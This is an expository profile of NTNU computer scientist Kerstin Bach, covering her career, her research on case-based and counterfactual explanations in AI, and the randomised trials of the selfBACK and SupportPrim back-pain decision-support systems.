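# Kerstin Bach on trustworthy, explainable and responsible AI

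## Who is Kerstin Bach, and where are these views on record?

Kerstin Bach is a computer scientist and professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. She researches software that helps people make difficult decisions, much of it for patients with back and neck pain and their clinicians. She holds senior posts at two Norwegian AI research institutions and often speaks in public about AI in health care and about trustworthy AI, roughly AI that people have good grounds to rely on. She has helped build AI systems herself, several of which have been tested in randomised clinical trials. She has published little of her own on policy, and much of what a reader might take for her opinion comes from co-authors or the institutions she works for.

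### From Hildesheim to Trondheim

Bach received her doctorate from the University of Hildesheim in Germany in 2012. Her NTNU staff profile lists her thesis as *Knowledge Acquisition for Case-Based Reasoning Systems*. Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding similar past cases and adapting their solutions. Knowledge acquisition means getting what experts know into a form that a program can use. This is slow because experts often cannot put into words how they judge two cases to be similar.

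In these early years she also took part in EU- and industry-funded projects at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Kerstin Bach*, a speaker biography from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. The subjects were industrial as often as medical. A 2011 conference paper with three colleagues covered diagnosing machine faults from service reports, and talks in 2012 and 2014 presented myCBR, an open-source tool for building case-based systems. Her publications turned to health in 2016, with the first paper on selfBACK, an EU-funded app for people with low back pain. Bach managed that project until 2021.

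Bach was an associate professor when ECAI 2020's *Kerstin Bach* introduced her to participants in that year's European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. By autumn 2023 she was a full professor, and NorwAI, the Norwegian Research Center for AI Innovation, announced her as its new research director shortly before its annual conference at the end of October. Bach said there was "no drama in the appointment", as her predecessor, Kjetil Nørvåg, was leaving on sabbatical.

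A year later Bach went on sabbatical too. In November 2024 NorwAI reported that Terje Brasethvik, who has a doctorate from NTNU and had spent ten years at the consultancy Bouvet, had taken over as research director that autumn for one year, and that Bach would return in the autumn of 2025. She very probably did. Her NTNU profile page, whose publication list runs into 2026, describes her as "currently" research director of NorwAI, director of the Norwegian Open AI Lab (NAIL) and deputy head of the university's Data and Artificial Intelligence unit. The biography is undated and may have been written before the sabbatical, and NTNU still lists three projects as "current" whose end dates fell in 2024 and 2025. But the biography matches the announced plan, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone else holds either directorship.

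The directorship of NAIL is the newer of the two appointments. In the 2023 interview NorwAI described Bach only as part of the lab.

### NorwAI and the Norwegian Open AI Lab

The two institutions are in the same department at NTNU, and outsiders confuse them often enough that NorwAI's interviewer asked Bach to explain the difference. She described NAIL as a hub where researchers meet, get help with their research, take part in public debates and develop new projects together, working with students and Norwegian partners. The lab has no connection with the company OpenAI. NorwAI is a programme funded until 2028 by the Research Council of Norway and the centre's partners, under a national scheme for research-based innovation. Its researchers work closely with companies on practical uses based on the companies' needs. Bach expected it to educate about 500 master's students and 20 to 40 doctoral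 candidates over its eight years.

In practice, NAIL and NorwAI overlap. NAIL also takes corporate money, and one of its funders, the bank SpareBank 1 SMN, is a NorwAI partner. The bank is giving the lab 40 million kroner over five years for research on responsible AI, work against financial crime and training for businesses in central Norway (NTNU, 2025). NAIL and NorwAI also hold a joint yearly event where partner companies meet students looking for a thesis project. If NTNU's profile is up to date, Bach now directs NAIL and leads NorwAI's research.

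Trust was part of NorwAI's purpose from the beginning. When the Research Council approved the centre, NTNU said it would develop theories, methods and technology for the "efficient and trustable" use of data-driven AI in industry. At the halfway point in 2024, the centre's international advisory board praised its start and recommended more attention to effects on society and to real problems in fields such as health care, education and finance. Brasethvik reported this in the interview with NorwAI and said that the "AI in Society" group would gain a professor and a doctoral student in 2025. The praise carries less weight because this is the centre's account of its own evaluation. The advice is more informative because it suggests that the centre was not already doing plenty of this work.

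The 2023 interviewer also told Bach that some people say NorwAI is a closed community that gives no insight into its work. "Absolutely not," she answered, and pointed to regular publications, prizes for its research fellows, popular lectures and a public preview of a Norwegian language model that August. These examples rebut the charge of secrecy about results, but they don't show whether outsiders can see what the partner companies do with those results, and the interviewer did not pursue that question.

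Bach told NorwAI that her main interest is methods for applied AI, and her description of her research has hardly changed since. Across different fields of application, she studies how to use knowledge and experience in intelligent systems, and "how to build systems that support complex, knowledge-intensive decisions using heterogeneous data sources". A knowledge-intensive decision, such as a physiotherapist's choice of treatment, depends on expertise as well as measurements. Heterogeneous data come in different forms, such as a patient's questionnaire answers and movement data from a wearable sensor. The systems are meant to support the decision, which a person still makes. Her 2012 thesis already dealt with how to get human experience into a machine.

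### The terms, with one example

A **decision support system** is a program that advises a person, who makes the final decision. For example, a program might compare a mortgage applicant's income, debts and payment history with those of earlier borrowers and recommend a refusal, but a bank employee decides whether to follow the recommendation.

Suppose also that the recommendation comes from a neural network with millions of internal numbers. The employee can see the input and the output but has no practical way to follow the steps between them, so the network is a **black-box model**. Opening the file would not help much, because the numbers mean nothing to a human reader.

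**Explainable AI** (XAI) refers to methods that let people understand why a system gave a particular output. AI Lund's *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a seminar announcement from Lund University's AI network, distinguishes between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers one output, for example that an applicant was rejected mainly because of credit card debt. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, for example that debt counts for more than income across all applications. The rejected applicant wants a local explanation, while a bank checking its software for unfairness needs both kinds.

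**Trustworthy AI** is the wider term. Before relying on the program, the bank should also know how often its recommendations turn out right, whether it copes with unusual applications or typing errors, and whether employees can and do overrule it. An explanation helps with some of this, but it doesn't by itself improve a bad model, and it can be wrong. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Colloquium with Prof. Barbara Hammer on Explainable AI* calls explainable AI a key component of trustworthy AI, but adds that it often remains unclear what information these methods provide and how reliable their explanations are.

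Inga Strümke, who works on explainable AI and AI ethics at NTNU and has published with Bach, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Intelligence explained* that it is "meaningless" to speak of trusting mechanical processes, because people trust actors and do not yet count machines among them. Her objection applies to loose talk of trusting an algorithm. It applies less to the definition used here, under which a system is trustworthy if people have good grounds for relying on it, because that can also be true of things that are not actors, such as bridges.

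### What is on record

The best sources for Bach's opinions are the few places where she speaks in the first person, including the 2023 interview. In that in-house piece, the centre presents its new research director as "a popular and forward-leaning profile" and challenges her only with the question about closedness. The interview is reliable on what Bach was willing to say for the centre, including a passing remark on the then-upcoming European AI Act, but of little use for finding out where she might disagree with the centre. A copy of her homepage on an unofficial site has a few sentences that are more personal. She writes that schools should teach AI early, "just like physics, biology, and chemistry", that researchers have a duty to speak about how the technology is developing, and that a male-dominated field needs more women if it is to build systems for all genders. The wording on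 that site is second-hand, and anyone quoting it should keep that in mind.

The research papers are far more plentiful, but the conclusions of a co-authored paper belong to the whole team. Of the publications from 2012 to 2026 that NTNU lists, Bach is the sole author of only four: her 2012 thesis, two pieces from 2018 and a preface. The main selfBACK trial, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, has 23 authors, most of whom presumably had no part in designing the AI. The papers closest to an argument of her own are those with a single co-author. They include one from 2020 with Paul Jarle Mork on explaining similarity in case-based systems, and five since 2023 with Betül Bayrak on explanations of individual outputs.

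Statements by colleagues and institutions are easy to misattribute to Bach. Brasethvik was holding Bach's post when he gave the 2024 interview, but his remarks on language models are his own. Strümke's warnings about AI are also her own. She is the lab's best-known figure in the Norwegian media, with a popular book, television appearances and a national prize for science communication.

NTNU lists fourteen talks and panels from 2024 under Bach's name only. Seven have "health" or "healthcare" in the title and an eighth is about selfBACK, which suggests that she is often invited to speak about health. Many were introductions for practitioners, including a Friday seminar for Hemit, the IT organisation of Central Norway's hospitals, on what AI is and how to use it. Neither NTNU's public list nor NorwAI's is complete. NorwAI's *User-oriented dissemination* has ten entries for Bach in 2025, including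 a panel on governance in Delft and a lecture on health data in Bremen, but only four of the ten are on her NTNU profile. NorwAI's list also omits at least two talks from 2024 that are on NTNU's.

Three of these events are most relevant to trustworthy AI. Their public listings give the title and occasion without an abstract or slides, so they show the subject of each talk but not the speaker's position.

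The most recent is "XAI for Trustworthy AI: Bridging Interpretability and Reliability", an invited seminar in 2025 at a School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science whose university isn't identified in either list. Interpretability is how well a person can follow what a model does, and reliability is how dependably the model gets things right. A model may have one without the other. A simple rule of thumb may be easy to follow but wrong half the time, while an accurate network may be opaque. The seminar's subject is therefore the same gap that Hammer's colloquium addressed. Only the research papers might show how Bach proposed to bridge it.

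"Involving Practitioners in Artificial Intelligence Development" was part of a workshop in Santiago de Compostela on 19 October 2024, held at that year's European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Nowaczyk, Spiliopoulou, Ragni and colleagues complain in their preface to the proceedings, *HAII5.0* (2024), that industry lags behind commerce in fitting AI to the people who use it, because industry pursued pure automation for many years. They wanted AI that works with people and supports them, "not replacing" them, even in mental work. The call for papers, HAII5.0 (2024), invited contributions on decision support, on recognising human uncertainty and on building expert knowledge into algorithms. These aims are the organisers' own, but Bach's research fits them closely, which may well be why she was on the programme.

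The earliest of the three was a panel in Barcelona on 13 June 2024, "AI for Safety-Critical Systems: How 'I' Should the AI be?" A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill, such as the control software of an aircraft, and the title is a pun about how much intelligence such a system should contain. The panel was part of a conference on reliable software that Ada-Europe (2024) has run since the early 1980s, with a particular focus on Ada, a programming language common in safety- and security-critical work. Cristina Seceleanu of Mälardalen University was to moderate, and the other invited experts were Irune Yarza of the research centre Ikerlan and Marta Barroso of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The conference programme also included a workshop on enabling the use of AI in safety-critical systems.

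Bach gave another talk in 2024, "Current and Future Trends in AI for Healthcare", at NTNU's European Conference in Brussels, and a recording of it exists. NTNU points viewers to the stream of the health session on its Brussels office's YouTube channel.

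## How should an AI system explain itself?

Bach's papers describe two main ways to explain an AI system's output. The system can show the user a similar past case, or it can show a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Bach developed both approaches with co-authors. The first is older and comes from the field of her doctorate.

### Reasoning from past cases

When a physiotherapist enters a new patient with back pain into a case-based system, the program first *retrieves* the most similar patients from its case base, a store of past problems and their solutions. It then *reuses* the best match's treatment plan, adapting it where the patients differ, for example by dropping an exercise that the new patient can't do. In the *revise* step, someone tries out the plan and corrects it if it fails. Finally, the program *retains* the new case, with the plan that worked, for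 later searches. Bayrak (2024) set out the same four steps in *Post-hoc XAI Methods*, a talk on doctoral research at NTNU. Bach and her colleagues used this method to build selfBACK and SupportPrim, which advises clinicians on muscle and joint pain.

Everything after retrieval depends on what the program counts as similar. Bach and Mork (2020), in *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*, describe the usual construction, which has two layers. A local similarity measure compares two patients on one attribute, such as age. The global measure adds up the local scores, giving each attribute a weight:

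sim(q, c) = Σ wᵢ · simᵢ(qᵢ, cᵢ), with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here q is the new patient (the query), c is a past case, simᵢ is the local measure for attribute i, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. If every local score lies between 0 and 1, so does the total.

In an invented example, a program compares a new patient with past cases A and B on pain, age and activity, giving pain the most weight and activity the least.

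| | Pain | Age | Activity | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Case B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

With the first set of weights, case A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.88 and ranks first. The program can explain the choice by listing what each feature added to the score: 0.45 from pain, 0.27 from activity and 0.16 from age. A physiotherapist can dispute that reasoning, perhaps because this patient's age matters more than usual.

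With the second set of weights, case B wins, although the patients are the same. B scores 0.1 higher than A on pain, 0.1 lower on age and 0.2 lower on activity, so B wins whenever the weight on pain exceeds the weight on age plus twice the weight on activity. If A recovered with strength training and B with walking, the suggested treatment changes too. "We chose this plan because it helped a similar patient" is therefore an incomplete explanation unless it also includes the weights and where they came from. According to Bach and Mork, developers can take the weights from experts, derive them from data or let the system learn them over time.

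Bach and Mork complained that case-based systems, which researchers often describe as open boxes, usually show the user only a total similarity score. They called this a "shallow explanation". To give a fuller one, they used a public dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage, some with diabetes, and drew three bar charts for each retrieved patient, showing the local similarities, the weights, and the product of the two. For one query, the second- and third-ranked patients had nearly the same total scores, 0.62 and 0.60. The charts showed that one matched the query mostly on blood glucose, while the other matched less well on glucose and better on body mass index.

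The charts were for knowledge engineers, who turn expertise into a working program, and for the medical experts who check the result. Bach and Mork wrote that experts refine a system better when they can follow its reasoning. They based this on their experience in mixed teams of AI and public health researchers and did not test it on users. They also did not report how accurately their case-based system predicted diabetes, though they gave a figure of about 78% for the best of eight standard machine-learning methods. Marin Veites and Bach (2022) continued the work on visualisation, again for developers and domain experts. Patients using a phone app may need something other than three bar charts per case.

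### A case-based twin for a black box

Many AI systems in health care don't reason from cases. A neural network that predicts a diagnosis, for example, can't identify the past patient behind its output. One remedy is to build a second, case-based system alongside it, used only for explanation. Keane and Kenny named such pairs "twin systems" in a 2019 survey, which appeared in a conference volume that Bach co-edited. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) traces the idea to work on neural networks from the 1990s. Typically, the developer extracts from the network how much each input feature matters and uses those numbers as weights in the case-based system, so that the same features should be important in both.

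Bayrak and Bach (2023), in *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, built a twin system with a separate case base for each class that the black-box model can predict. They used SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its input features according to how much each contributed, as the feature weights. They calculated the values separately for each class because a feature that helps identify severe depression may be of little use in identifying mild depression. Experts can adjust the weights, the local similarity measures or the data.

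When the black box makes a prediction, the program searches all the case bases for the past case most similar to the new one. It presents that case as a *supportive* explanation if the case belongs to the class that the black box predicted, and as a *contrastive* explanation, in effect a warning, if it belongs to another class. The program shows the two cases side by side, with the attributes sorted by importance and difference, and gives the similarity score as a measure of confidence.

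Bayrak and Bach tested the twin on three datasets: questionnaires from 105 Mexican students screened for depression, records of how much 230 people used the selfBACK app, and a public dataset on wine quality. In each case the black box was a small neural network that sorted items into three classes. They also proposed scoring the twin by its *rigidity*, defined as |1 − support / accuracy|, where *support* is the share of the black box's predictions for which the twin found a supportive case. A lower score is better because, they reasoned, a twin should support a model about as often as the model is right.

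| Dataset | Test cases | Black-box accuracy | Predictions supported | Wrong predictions supported, at least | Rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 21 | 24% | 10 | 5 | 0.98 |
| App use | 69 | 58% | 48 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Wine | 1,950 | 77% | 1,930 | about 430 | 0.29 |

The fifth column follows from the others. A model that is 77% accurate on 1,950 wines makes about 450 mistakes, and the twin withheld support only 20 times, so it must have supplied a reassuring precedent for at least 430 wrong predictions. Bayrak and Bach noticed the problem. They wrote that the twin and the network behaved alike on this dataset and left the dependence between them to future work. (They print a rigidity of 0.22 for the wine test, but their own formula gives about 0.29.)

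Rigidity also doesn't measure whether the supported predictions are the correct ones, because it only compares two percentages. A twin that supported a random 77% of the wine predictions would get a perfect score but give the user no information about which predictions are correct. A clinician would want to know how often supported predictions are right compared with unsupported ones, and the paper doesn't report this.

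Bach has continued to work on the idea. NTNU lists a 2025 paper with Rebecca Sophia Sylvester and Håvard Kallestad on a twin system that explains predictions of whether a person is asleep or awake.

### What would have changed the answer?

An AI system can explain a decision by pointing to a similar past case, or by giving a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different to change the outcome. NTNU's explainable AI group, which includes Bach, gives the example of telling a loan applicant how much less to borrow and how much more to earn to qualify. People often find counterfactuals more useful than a ranking of features, because they learn what they might do.

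Bayrak and Bach first combined the two approaches by storing past cases paired with counterfactuals. For a new case, the program finds the most similar pair and shows how its two members differ. Their next method, PertCF (2023), generates a new counterfactual for each case in a table of data. It starts from a source case and a target case, and moves each feature of the source towards the target in proportion to the feature's SHAP value, so important features move furthest. The program repeats this until it reaches a set number of rounds or two successive candidates barely differ. *PertCF* recommends five rounds for one public credit dataset.

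Counterfactuals are harder to produce for an electrocardiogram (ECG) than for a table. An ECG records several signals, or channels, at once, with many measurements a second, and changing a few isolated points may flip a model's diagnosis while producing a trace that no heart could make. Bayrak and Bach's *PerCE* (2025) therefore changes whole stretches of time and whole channels. It chooses them by scrambling each part of the signal and observing the effect on the model, which gives an estimate of how much the model depends on that part. It also anchors every counterfactual to a real recording from the training data, to keep the result physiologically plausible. The counterfactual shows a cardiologist what minimal change to the ECG would have led the model to another diagnosis.

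One competitor to PerCE is the method that Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues present in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025). They say that current methods for such data usually prioritise one of accuracy, closeness to the original or a small number of changes, and rarely achieve all three. Their method optimises for several goals at once. Bach and Bayrak returned to the problem in 2026, in a paper with Maciej Mozolewski and Grzegorz Nalepa on sparse explanations of ECGs, meaning explanations that change as little of the recording as possible.

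### How good is an explanation?

Anyone comparing these methods needs a way to score them. Bayrak and Bach (2024), in *Evaluation of Instance-based Explanations*, surveyed the existing measures and found that researchers used inconsistent terms and metrics. They proposed a single notation, described the trade-offs between measures and released a free program, CEval, that now calculates 14 of them. Among the most important are:

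- **Validity:** the share of counterfactuals that really do flip the model's prediction.
- **Proximity:** the distance between the original case and the counterfactual.
- **Sparsity:** the share of features that changed.
- **Feasibility:** the distance from the counterfactual to real cases in the training data.
- **Constraint violation:** the share of counterfactuals that break a rule set by the user, for instance that age must stay the same.

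These goals conflict. The nearest point at which a prediction flips may be far from any real patient, and a more realistic counterfactual may need more changes. The software for Bayrak's *CEval* includes a demonstration of this with income data. In one setting, 90% of the counterfactuals from a popular method flipped the prediction, but half of them broke a constraint, so reporting only validity (whether the prediction flips) would have made the method look successful.

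Two years later, the field was no better organized. Dembinsky et al. (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and needed 41 groups to sort the metrics they found.

A more serious difficulty is that the metrics may not capture what people want. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each person rated 12 of them on qualities such as how understandable, plausible and satisfying they were. The researchers compared these ratings with seven standard metrics, including proximity and sparsity. Across all 85 explanations, only the metric for how much closer a counterfactual lies to its predicted class than to any other class correlated significantly with overall perceived quality, and that correlation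 was modest (0.31). The other six had correlations below 0.1.

The results also varied by subject. Liedeker and colleagues concluded that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller explanations for obesity, while for heart disease no metric tracked the ratings. Combining metrics hardly helped. In their most detailed example, which predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse. With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, but one would expect a good substitute for asking people to show a strong relationship with their ratings. The raters were members of the public recruited online, and cardiologists might judge differently.

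In Bayrak's own user study, reported in the 2024 talk, sparsity predicted satisfaction well, though Bayrak limits this finding to the task tested. Novices preferred explanations by example, while expert users preferred explanations by feature. If that holds in medicine, patients and clinicians will need different explanations of the same output, and developers won't be able to use a single score to choose the best one.

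### Counterfactuals about the model and about the world

Users may also read more into a counterfactual than it shows. Suppose a model predicts slow recovery for a patient with back pain who walks 2,000 steps a day, and the prediction flips at 6,000 steps. This shows that the model's prediction depends on step count, but not that walking more would speed up recovery, because the patient may be walking little on account of severe pain. It would therefore be a mistake for the patient to read the explanation as medical advice.

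Anna Rodum Bjøru, Helge Langseth, Inga Strümke and Bach address this gap in *Causal Post-hoc XAI*, a systematic literature review published in the journal *Machine Learning* in July 2026. They sort post-hoc methods into three types. Observational methods use associations between inputs and outputs. Internally causal methods measure the direct effect of the input features on the model's output. Externally causal methods trace how real-world concepts affect the output through the inputs. For an ECG, an internally causal explanation might refer to the voltage in a certain half-second, while an externally causal one might refer to an irregular heartbeat, as a doctor would.

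The four reviewers consider externally causal methods promising because they offer a vocabulary that people understand and counterfactuals in the strict sense used in causal theory. But someone has to supply a causal model of the subject, and in medicine that knowledge is often incomplete. Bjøru's doctoral thesis, *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, which Bach co-supervised, partly addresses this problem with a way to calculate a range for the answer when experts can specify only part of the causal model. Bjøru found that it is more accurate and needs less computation than existing techniques. The complete method for explaining a model in this way is still a proof of concept, well behind case-based reasoning in practical use.

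### Rudin's objection: why explain a black box at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read directly. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be an equally good model, so the black box would be unnecessary. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. She also disputed the belief that readable models are generally less accurate.

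*Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, warns that tools which attribute a prediction to individual inputs rely on assumptions about the data that rarely hold. The 2023 twin and PertCF both use one such tool, SHAP, so errors in the SHAP values would carry over into their explanations. NTNU's explainable AI group acknowledges that explanations can be inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

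Bayrak and Bach's depression test also provides some support for Rudin's view. The neural network was right 24% of the time, worse than guessing among three classes. A plain case-based system reached 52% after the researchers added a count of how many of a student's answers matched those expected from a person with depression. The exact figures mean little with 21 test cases, but on these numbers a clinic would do better to drop the network and use only the case-based system, which was meant to explain it. Ahmed, Barua, Begum and colleagues (2023), in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, likewise argue that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability does not exist in many settings.

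The best reply to the charge of misdescription is that the explanations in Bach's papers are fairly modest and a user can check them. A retrieved patient is a real patient with a known outcome, whatever happened inside the network. A counterfactual may leave out a great deal, but it is even easier to verify, because a user can run the changed input through the model and see whether the prediction flips. The reply works reasonably well for counterfactuals but less well for the twin, whose user is likely to take a supportive case as a sign of how the network reached its prediction. For raw signals such as ECGs, a readable model that performs well may not be available. Where one is, Rudin's advice stands, and Bach's teams have in effect followed it in health projects that use case-based reasoning directly.

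The reply doesn't address over-reliance, the tendency to accept a system's output when one should question it. A true explanation can still mislead. In the wine test, each of the roughly 430 supported errors came with a real, similar wine of the wrong class. A clinician shown a real, similar patient in the same way might well feel reassured. Bayrak and Bach did not test whether people accept more errors under these conditions and named a user study as future work. The 2026 experiment by Liedeker and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because they asked people what they thought of explanations but did not measure whether those people then made better decisions.

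### Strümke's objection: trust in whom?

Strümke's objection to talk of trusting machines also applies to medical software. She told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that asking whether to trust a machine-learning model is like asking whether to have confidence in a quadratic equation. On this view, the people to trust or distrust are those who built the system, tested it and decided to use it. The term "trustworthy AI" draws attention away from them, so a hospital using it may forget to ask whether it can trust its software supplier.

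Defining trustworthiness as good grounds for reliance answers much of this objection, and Strümke's reasons for wanting explanations fit that definition. She says that people can't protect their interests if they don't understand what is going on, and that models may have found answers that humans could not. She also wrote the causal review with Bach, so the two evidently agree that the work is worth doing, even if they might describe its purpose differently.

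The objection has practical force. Bayrak and Bach's twin presents its similarity score as "confidence". A score of 0.9 means that two cases are alike under the chosen weights, but a user could easily read it as a 90% chance that the prediction is right. Strümke has also written that every explanation is a simplification and that somebody must decide what to leave out. In the invented example of cases A and B, that person is whoever set the weight on pain at 0.5 or 0.7, and a patient who wants to know why the program recommended walking would need to ask that person as well.

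## What do the health projects show about data, privacy and human control?

Bach's health projects tested case-based advice in randomised trials with well over a thousand patients. In one trial, the patients who received the advice did slightly better than the others. In another, they did no better. In a third, which tested SupportPrim, the system that left most control with clinicians, they did worse on one of the two main measures.

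### What Bach has said about health AI

Bach's clearest public remark on the subject came in February 2016, a month after selfBACK began. Bach said in Norwegian SciTech News' *A wristband and an app for a better back* (2016) that patients should be able to open the app and "see how and why they should follow the advice given". Bach wanted explanations that patients could use, whereas Bach's later papers on visualising similarity were for developers and medical experts.

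Five years later, with the app finished, Bach explained its method to lay readers in Norwegian SciTech News' *New app helps relieve back pain* (2021). The app matches a new user's answers with those of earlier users and adapts its advice based on how well those people did. Bach does not discuss privacy, data quality or the clinician's role in either interview.

Bach has since spoken about health AI at many events, including an innovation breakfast at Trondheim Tech Port in June 2023 and the 2024 conference in Brussels. On 27 November 2025, Bach gave a talk in Bremen whose title translates as "Health data as an engine of innovation", with selfBACK and the Norwegian health survey HUNT4 as examples. According to idw's *Bremen Symposium AI in Health* (2025), about 120 people from medicine, nursing, business, politics and other fields discussed topics including when AI really benefits patients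 and professionals. The public notices of these talks don't include Bach's answer, so it is easier to see how Bach's teams handled data and control in the systems they built.

### From a patient's answers to a weekly plan

A new selfBACK user answers questions about lifestyle and back problems, and a wristband records steps and other activity. The program builds a one-week plan based on what worked for similar users, then questions the user again when the week ends and revises the plan.

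*Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based self-management intervention to support sick-listed individuals* (Aasdahl, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle in more detail for SmaRTWork, a successor app that keeps selfBACK's core logic. The weekly questions cover pain, sleep, stress, fear of movement and ability to work, among other things, and the app skips questions that don't apply. The plan has a step goal, a set of strength and flexibility exercises with short videos, and a daily educational message of about 140 characters. The app suggests walking a little more to users who reached last week's step goal, and it gives no new plan to users who don't open it.

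SupportPrim applies the same method to a physiotherapist's patients. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders* that it was built because the usual treatments for muscle and joint pain either lack evidence or have small or short-lived effects, and because patients vary so much that guidelines are hard to apply to individuals. Past patients might be a better guide. NTNU describes the system as a database of earlier patients who were treated successfully, a program that searches it, and a panel that displays the closest matches. Bach led the development of the AI part.

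Both systems learn from successful cases, a weakness in the data that good retrieval can't fix. Back pain often eases without treatment, so a past patient who did strength exercises and recovered may have been helped by them or may have recovered anyway. A case base that leaves out failures can't show how many similar patients did the same exercises and got no better. Most of the data also come from patients' own reports, so two people with much the same pain may score it differently and receive different plans.

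### Who decides?

In 2018 Bach, Cindy Marling, Mork and colleagues published a design for a clinician dashboard in the *Journal of Intelligent Information Systems*. The dashboard was meant to support "co-decision making", in which a patient with low back pain and a general practitioner, physiotherapist or chiropractor would look at the patient's selfBACK data together and agree on what to do next. The paper specifies what the dashboard should do, sketches its screens and describes scenarios of its use. The design gave the patient a say and required that both patient and clinician see the information behind the advice, so human oversight involved more than a clinician's right to reject a recommendation.

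The 2018 paper was a design study and did not test whether busy clinicians would work this way. SupportPrim tested a related idea. Its trial registration, ISRCTN's *Optimizing management of musculoskeletal pain disorders in primary physiotherapy care*, also describes a dashboard for shared decision-making. *Acceptance and use of a clinical decision support system* (Granviken, Meisingset, Vasseljen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews, held before the trial, with physiotherapists and patients who had used the system.

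Both groups found it acceptable and usable. The physiotherapists liked it for preparing consultations because it gave them a broad picture of the patient's physical, psychological and social situation. It also helped them build a relationship with the patient. But when choosing a treatment, they used it mainly to back up their own choices. They did not involve patients much more than before or learn much from the similar patients on the screen. Granviken and colleagues concluded that the system did not appear to influence clinical reasoning much. They suggested that it held data on too few past patients or had not been introduced well enough in the clinics, and they recommended extensive training.

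The physiotherapists kept control so completely that the system's advice hardly mattered, whereas the usual worry about decision support is that people will accept its advice too readily. Keeping control in this way is safe if the advice is bad but wasteful if it is good, and the interviews don't show which it was. The 2018 design had also promised patients control, which a physiotherapist's control does not provide. Four of SupportPrim's researchers have since returned to the question of control. *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders* (Klevanger, Bones and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that such systems affect who has the authority to decide, even while they assist with the decision.

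### Did patients get better?

*Effectiveness of app-delivered, tailored self-management support for adults* (Sandal, Bach and colleagues, 2021) reports the main selfBACK trial. Anna Marcuzzi, Anne Lovise Nordstoga, Bach and colleagues ran a further selfBACK trial among patients referred to specialist care for neck or back pain, and published it in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023. *Personalised decision support in the management of patients with musculoskeletal pain* (Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues, 2024) reports the SupportPrim trial. The table gives the trials' main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

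| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| selfBACK, 2021 | 461 | App plus usual care, against usual care | Disability at 3 months, on a 24-point scale | 0.79 points better with the app (0.06 to 1.51) |
| selfBACK, 2023 | 294 in three groups | App plus usual care, against usual care | Muscle and joint health at 3 months, on a 56-point scale | 0.62 points better with the app (−1.66 to 2.90) |
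| selfBACK, 2023 | Same trial | App, against a self-help website | Same outcome | 1.08 points better with the app (−1.24 to 3.41) |
| SupportPrim, 2024 | 724 | System plus usual care, against usual care | Patient feels better overall at 12 weeks | 55.4% against 54.8%; odds ratio 1.18 (0.50 to 2.78) |
| SupportPrim, 2024 | Same trial | Same comparison | Clinically important gain in function at 12 weeks | 59.7% against 70.3%; odds ratio 0.41 (0.20 to 0.85) |

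The 2021 trial favoured selfBACK, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, but the average gain was less than one point out of 24. Aasdahl and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original trial, now call the gain "small" and "clinically uncertain".

Norwegian SciTech News made the result sound larger. It reported that 52% of app users had major improvements in their back pain after three months, against 39% of the control group. The percentages are correct, but they refer to patients whose disability score fell by at least four points, and disability is different from pain. They are consistent with the small average difference between the groups, because such a difference can move a fair number of people across a threshold. A patient deciding whether to use the app should know both the average difference and the percentages.

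The control group in the 2021 trial received no app, so the trial can't show whether the gain came from AI tailoring or from having any decent exercise programme on one's phone. The 2023 trial was a better test of the AI because one group used a self-help website that did not tailor its advice. The app had no clear advantage over the website or usual care. The confidence intervals allow for a small benefit but make a large one unlikely in these patients, who had already reached specialist care and may have been harder to help.

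SupportPrim's researchers randomised 44 physiotherapists, rather than individual patients, so that no therapist had to switch between working with and without the system. Almost equal shares of patients in the two groups felt better overall, but the interval around that result is very wide and is compatible with considerable benefit or considerable harm. The control group did better on function by nearly 11 percentage points. This difference was statistically significant, but smaller than the 15 points the researchers had specified in advance.

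This is not enough to conclude that SupportPrim harms patients. PEDro, a database of physiotherapy trials, rates the study 5 out of 10 for quality. Allocation was not concealed, patients and therapists knew which group they were in, and results for function were missing for about 17% of patients. Still, people who know they are getting a new treatment more often overstate its benefits than understate them, so the lack of blinding doesn't easily explain a result in favour of usual care.

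SupportPrim had much of what people ask of trustworthy AI. It based its recommendations on past patients whose cases the physiotherapist could look at, and the physiotherapist could ignore the recommendations. Its patients did no better overall and may have done worse on function. An explainable system under a clinician's control can therefore fail to improve outcomes, and a hospital that has checked only for these features does not yet know whether the system is worth using.

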